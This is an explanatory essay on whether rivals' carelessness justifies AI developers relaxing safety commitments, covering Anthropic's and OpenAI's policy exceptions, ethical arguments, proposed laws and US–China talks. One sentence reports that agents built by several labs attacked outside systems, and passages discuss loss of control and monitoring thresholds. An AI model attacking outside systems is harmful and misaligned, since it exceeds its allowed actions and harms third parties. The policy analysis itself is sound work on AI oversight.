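A rival's carelessness justifies less caution from a developer only if hurrying would change who wins, the developer would stay clearly safer than its rival while hurrying, and the danger of losing is both near and very serious. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless written exceptions into their safety policies that apply when rivals are careless. Both say they would prefer common standards. Congress could impose a rule on American companies, though President Trump opposes slowing down. The United States and China have agreed only to hold talks.

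### Exceptions for rivals in the companies' own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

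Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals. The second is stricter and contains what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The company wrote about these stricter recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

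Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic dropped the promise before any rival had forced it to, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

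The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such AI should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model's weights and that the model has no dangerous goals. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, detailed logs and published risk reports, but no guarantee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps this reasoning. One way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. METR's October estimate for Anthropic's models was close to a doubling, so the difference between the lists may soon matter in practice.

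Anthropic still aims to follow the stricter list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is better than no commitment, but if every laboratory waits for evidence about the others, all of them can keep their word while none follows the list. Conditional promises work only if some company goes first or an outsider can tell each company what the others are doing.

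People close to the policy disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, someone who had pushed for the new version wrote that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar ones. The writer accepted that the company had let people think of the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the change was massive because the old text was worded as unconditional. The commenter seems right, because outsiders could rely on the old promise until Anthropic publicly withdrew it, whereas the new one depends on how Anthropic judges its competitors.

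OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It set itself four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risk has really changed
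- admit the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's

In a later document on meeting new laws, OpenAI described this framework as still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after a rival's release that outsiders can see. But staying slightly safer than the least careful company is a weak standard if that company keeps becoming less careful.

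Sam Altman has since taken a firmer line. He wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also thought such policies had focused too much on the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any major round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable.

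### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons agrees that nobody should do this work, but says that somebody else would take the job. If the replacement would do the same work equally well and at the same time, refusing the job would not change which weapons are developed or when.

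AI developers are imperfect replacements for one another. If the leading company declines to build a dangerous system and the next company is three months behind, the system arrives three months later. The delay could be longer if followers were copying the leader. Rivals may also slow down in response, as two of the laboratories in Gan's model do when the third holds back, though under other assumptions they speed up. So a developer that defends its speed by saying rivals would build the system anyway has to show that its speed has almost no influence on theirs.

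Glover also imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later, to ease their consciences, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk has the same flaw, because five companies could each meet it and together add a great deal of risk.

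The excuse also assumes that somebody will certainly build the technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people hold back from valuable technologies all the time. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, even though these might make them more competitive and there is no explicit agreement to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also criticises treating a delay as worthless because it cannot last for ever.

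She also thinks coordination does not require a world government. Researchers can agree on precautions, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and stigma can discourage work that no law forbids.

Grace's examples show that delay is possible, but most of them involve less money and military advantage than AI. Some also show that restraint can do harm. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She claims only that slowing some AI research is "probably" worthwhile as a first guess, and that people should think about it properly before dismissing it.

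### "Better us than them"

A developer might accept that its choice matters and claim that it should win because it is more careful. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can have a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

The case for taking the job depends on George working more slowly than the other chemist would. If he worked just as eagerly, he would lose that justification. Similarly, a company that joins a race in order to be the careful one loses its justification for joining when it drops its careful methods to keep up.

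How much caution can it give up? Suppose a careful developer's system would cause a disaster 10% of the time and its rival's 20%. Without hurrying, the careful developer wins 40% of the time, so the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. Hurrying raises its chance of winning to 60%. The total risk then falls only if:

*rise in own risk* < (*gain in chance of winning* ÷ *chance of winning when hurrying*) × *difference in risk*

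Here the careful developer can accept an increase in its own risk of at most (0.2 ÷ 0.6) × 10 points, or 3.3 points. Its risk can rise only from 10% to about 13%, even though the rival is twice as dangerous.

The rival's reaction can cancel even that reduction in risk. If the careful developer cuts corners and its risk rises to 12%, the total risk falls to 15.2% as long as the rival does not react. If the rival also cuts corners and its risk rises to 22%, the total returns to 16%, even if the rival wins no more often as a result.

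Evidence about whether a developer is more careful than its rivals should come from someone other than the developer, because founders easily believe that they would be the safe ones. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety, and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new laboratory may have been more careful than the one it was reacting to, but together they also turned a field with few leaders into a race among many. In Armstrong's model, adding teams makes disaster more likely.

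The claim is more convincing when American laboratories make it about Chinese rivals than about each other. The DeepSeek comparison that Anthropic cited suggests a real difference in protection against misuse, but it is weaker evidence about who would keep control of a much more powerful system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each had agents that attacked outside systems.

### Supreme emergency

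Some supporters of haste would say that a Chinese victory would be so terrible that ordinary limits no longer apply. The best-known account of such an exception is Michael Walzer's, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, except possibly in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, so a grave but distant danger does not qualify.

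Walzer thought that Britain might have met both tests when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and bombers were its only way of striking back. He argued that the excuse no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, although most of the bombing of German cities came later. He also rejected the excuse for Hiroshima, because Japan in 1945 did not pose that sort of threat.

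A lasting worldwide dictatorship would be bad enough to justify dropping slower, safety-oriented methods to prevent it, and Scott Bessent has implied that a Chinese victory in AI would be too. Losing customers to OpenAI clearly would not be bad enough. A Chinese lead in AI probably would not be either if China still could not overcome American nuclear weapons.

It is harder to show that the danger is near. China trails by about seven months, and a country can be overtaken in AI without being conquered. A supporter of racing could fairly reply that if AI is improving itself, the last chance to act comes long before the defeat, just as Britain did not wait for German troops to land. But this is a reason to hurry only when the careful method would take longer than the remaining lead, and a few weeks of testing fit easily into seven months.

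Walzer's exception also applies only where a country has no other way to save itself. The United States can still tighten chip controls, protect model weights and pay for parallel safety work. Hurried AI development also endangers the people it is supposed to save, whereas British bombing did not put Britain's own population at risk of extinction. If the chance of losing control of AI is anywhere near the chance of a Chinese conquest, hurrying is a poor way to protect them.

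### The people who never agreed

An AI disaster could harm billions of people who have no say in how fast Anthropic or OpenAI works. If haste added one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, it would add about 80 million expected deaths.

Imposing a risk without consent is not always wrong. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines fly over people's houses. Most people accept these risks because the danger is small, they benefit from transport, and public authorities set the rules. Frontier AI offers large benefits too, but the risk may be far larger, and companies still make most of the decisions about it. People have not consented to extra danger from Anthropic just because a rival such as OpenAI is already endangering them.

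Holding back can also harm people who never agreed to it. A more careless company might win, and useful discoveries would come later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. So the need for consent cannot rule out every risk or determine which speed is best.

Nobody can ask eight billion people individually whether AI developers should hold back. But a legislature answers to at least some of those at risk, while a company's executives answer mainly to shareholders, which bears on who should decide. Amodei accepts that society must have a say. An American law would still give no say to people who cannot vote in American elections, which is a reason to want an international agreement as well.

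### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a company can use competition to make its rivals more careful, which he calls the "race to the top". In his second essay on pacing, he explains that this means showing that a responsible practice works, then letting the market push other companies to copy it. He does not use the term to mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

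A developer's responsible practices can influence its rivals through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

There is some evidence that one developer's safety measures can spread to its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too, according to Alberto. But admitting evaluators slows a company very little, and slowing down has spread less well. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom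 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low, thinks the extra influence doesn't justify the acceleration. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works from second place, only less powerfully. He also objects that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small but doesn't really argue for it.

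Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect on the whole, but he worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much candidates care about it. A company that fell far behind would probably lose much of its influence, as well as money for safety research. But Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can set an example while staying near the front.

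### What Amodei wants the law to require

A developer's voluntary example would matter less if a common rule bound everyone. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards such a rule: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, limits on speed agreed between democratic countries and their companies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because he expected lawmaking to be slow.

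In November he proposed five principles for an American law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
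2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit government supervisors.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
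5. **Pacing.** Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed a set level of capability without a matching improvement in safety.

The waiting period limits recursive self-improvement. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about eight days if the new model made research 10% faster, and by 45 days if it made research twice as fast. If new models kept coming out at the recent rate, the waits would overlap, and researchers would always be working with AI at least two or three months old.

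Amodei's fifth principle is the least developed. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power but leaves an agency to set the levels. Mynavi News reports that he would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they had followed the rules.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each one. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence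 to preserve human control*.

Their argument for shared standards is partly commercial. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they wrote that more cautious companies would be at a disadvantage without such standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

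OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number is better. More precisely:

*perplexity* = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

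A model's perplexity score depends on which text a laboratory uses and how it divides that text into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity barely changed. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

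Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei, by contrast, wants the law to specify who can stop a company. He argues that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

### What governments have agreed

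The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September, is the closest thing the United States has to a common rule. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Six leading companies signed it, so it could help each learn how careful the others are. But it is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

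After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that month, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. At the end of that month, Amodei singled out the reporting channel, a concrete step, for praise.

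| Arrangement | What it covers | Who could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles (proposed) | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | Regulators |
| OpenAI's shared standards (proposed) | Capability compared with people's | Not specified |
| White House Accord (signed) | Internal controls and audits | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue (announced) | Talks and incident reports | Nobody |

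A hotline between rivals can be a first step toward broader agreements. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and there may not be nine years to agree on limits for AI.

### What stands in the way

Competition law is the first difficulty for companies that want to act together. American law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore thinks some kinds of coordination need government support. Altman replied in September that companies don't have to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence. These views are compatible, because each company can admit auditors and write safety cases on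 its own, while an agreement to limit the pace of development is much riskier legally. A law that set the limit would solve this problem, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with one another.

Some rules would also be harder to check than others. An embedded evaluator could easily see that a company had begun a large training run. The evaluator would find it harder to tell whether an engineer had used a new model for safety work, which Amodei would allow during the waiting period, or to make the next model more capable. Countries do not yet give each other such access. Fist and colleagues want the American government to speed up development of verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could still make agreements.

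Political opposition is the largest obstacle for now. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Mike Johnson opposes both a moratorium and a transnational regulator. An international speed limit on Amodei's terms would also be a bad deal for China. He wants to keep the chip controls that hold China back, so an equal limit would preserve the American lead. China might still accept it if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than staying second, but there is little public sign that they do.

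Supporters of the urgency argument have to show that a common rule is unachievable, but these obstacles show only that none exists yet. It is plausible that a treaty with China is unachievable in the next year or two, but not that a law covering American companies is, since the heads of the two leading laboratories have publicly asked for shared standards. A politician who blocks that law cannot also argue that its absence is unavoidable.

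### Too helpful to incumbents, or too weak?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams would let the leading companies write them and shut others out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also told readers on 30 November that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. That concern about officials is a good reason to give companies a right of appeal and to make regulators publish their reasons.

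Whether the rules favour incumbents depends on the rule. Compulsory tests cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they favour large companies, although Amodei would exempt developers far from the frontier. The waiting period could have the opposite effect if lawmakers applied it only to models much more capable than the best existing one, because the leader would have to wait while followers caught up.

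The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of companies capturing their regulator, because that usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while people are debating AI rules in public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view and a reason for suspicion. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

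Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this objection by making evaluators compulsory, but it would still matter who paid them.

Other critics think the five principles would do too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, considers the 60 to 90 days too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot yet tell which models will prove dangerous, so case-by-case approval could give risky development official endorsement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports these objections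 and describes a stricter bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

Westover and Sheffield identify a real weakness in the fifth principle, which depends on tests that may miss new dangers. The waiting period has less of this problem because it applies even when every test looks good. Yoon is probably right that 90 days would not prevent an acceleration, but an agency could lengthen the wait, and tightening an existing law would be quicker than passing a new one.

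Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company had supported was the October draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
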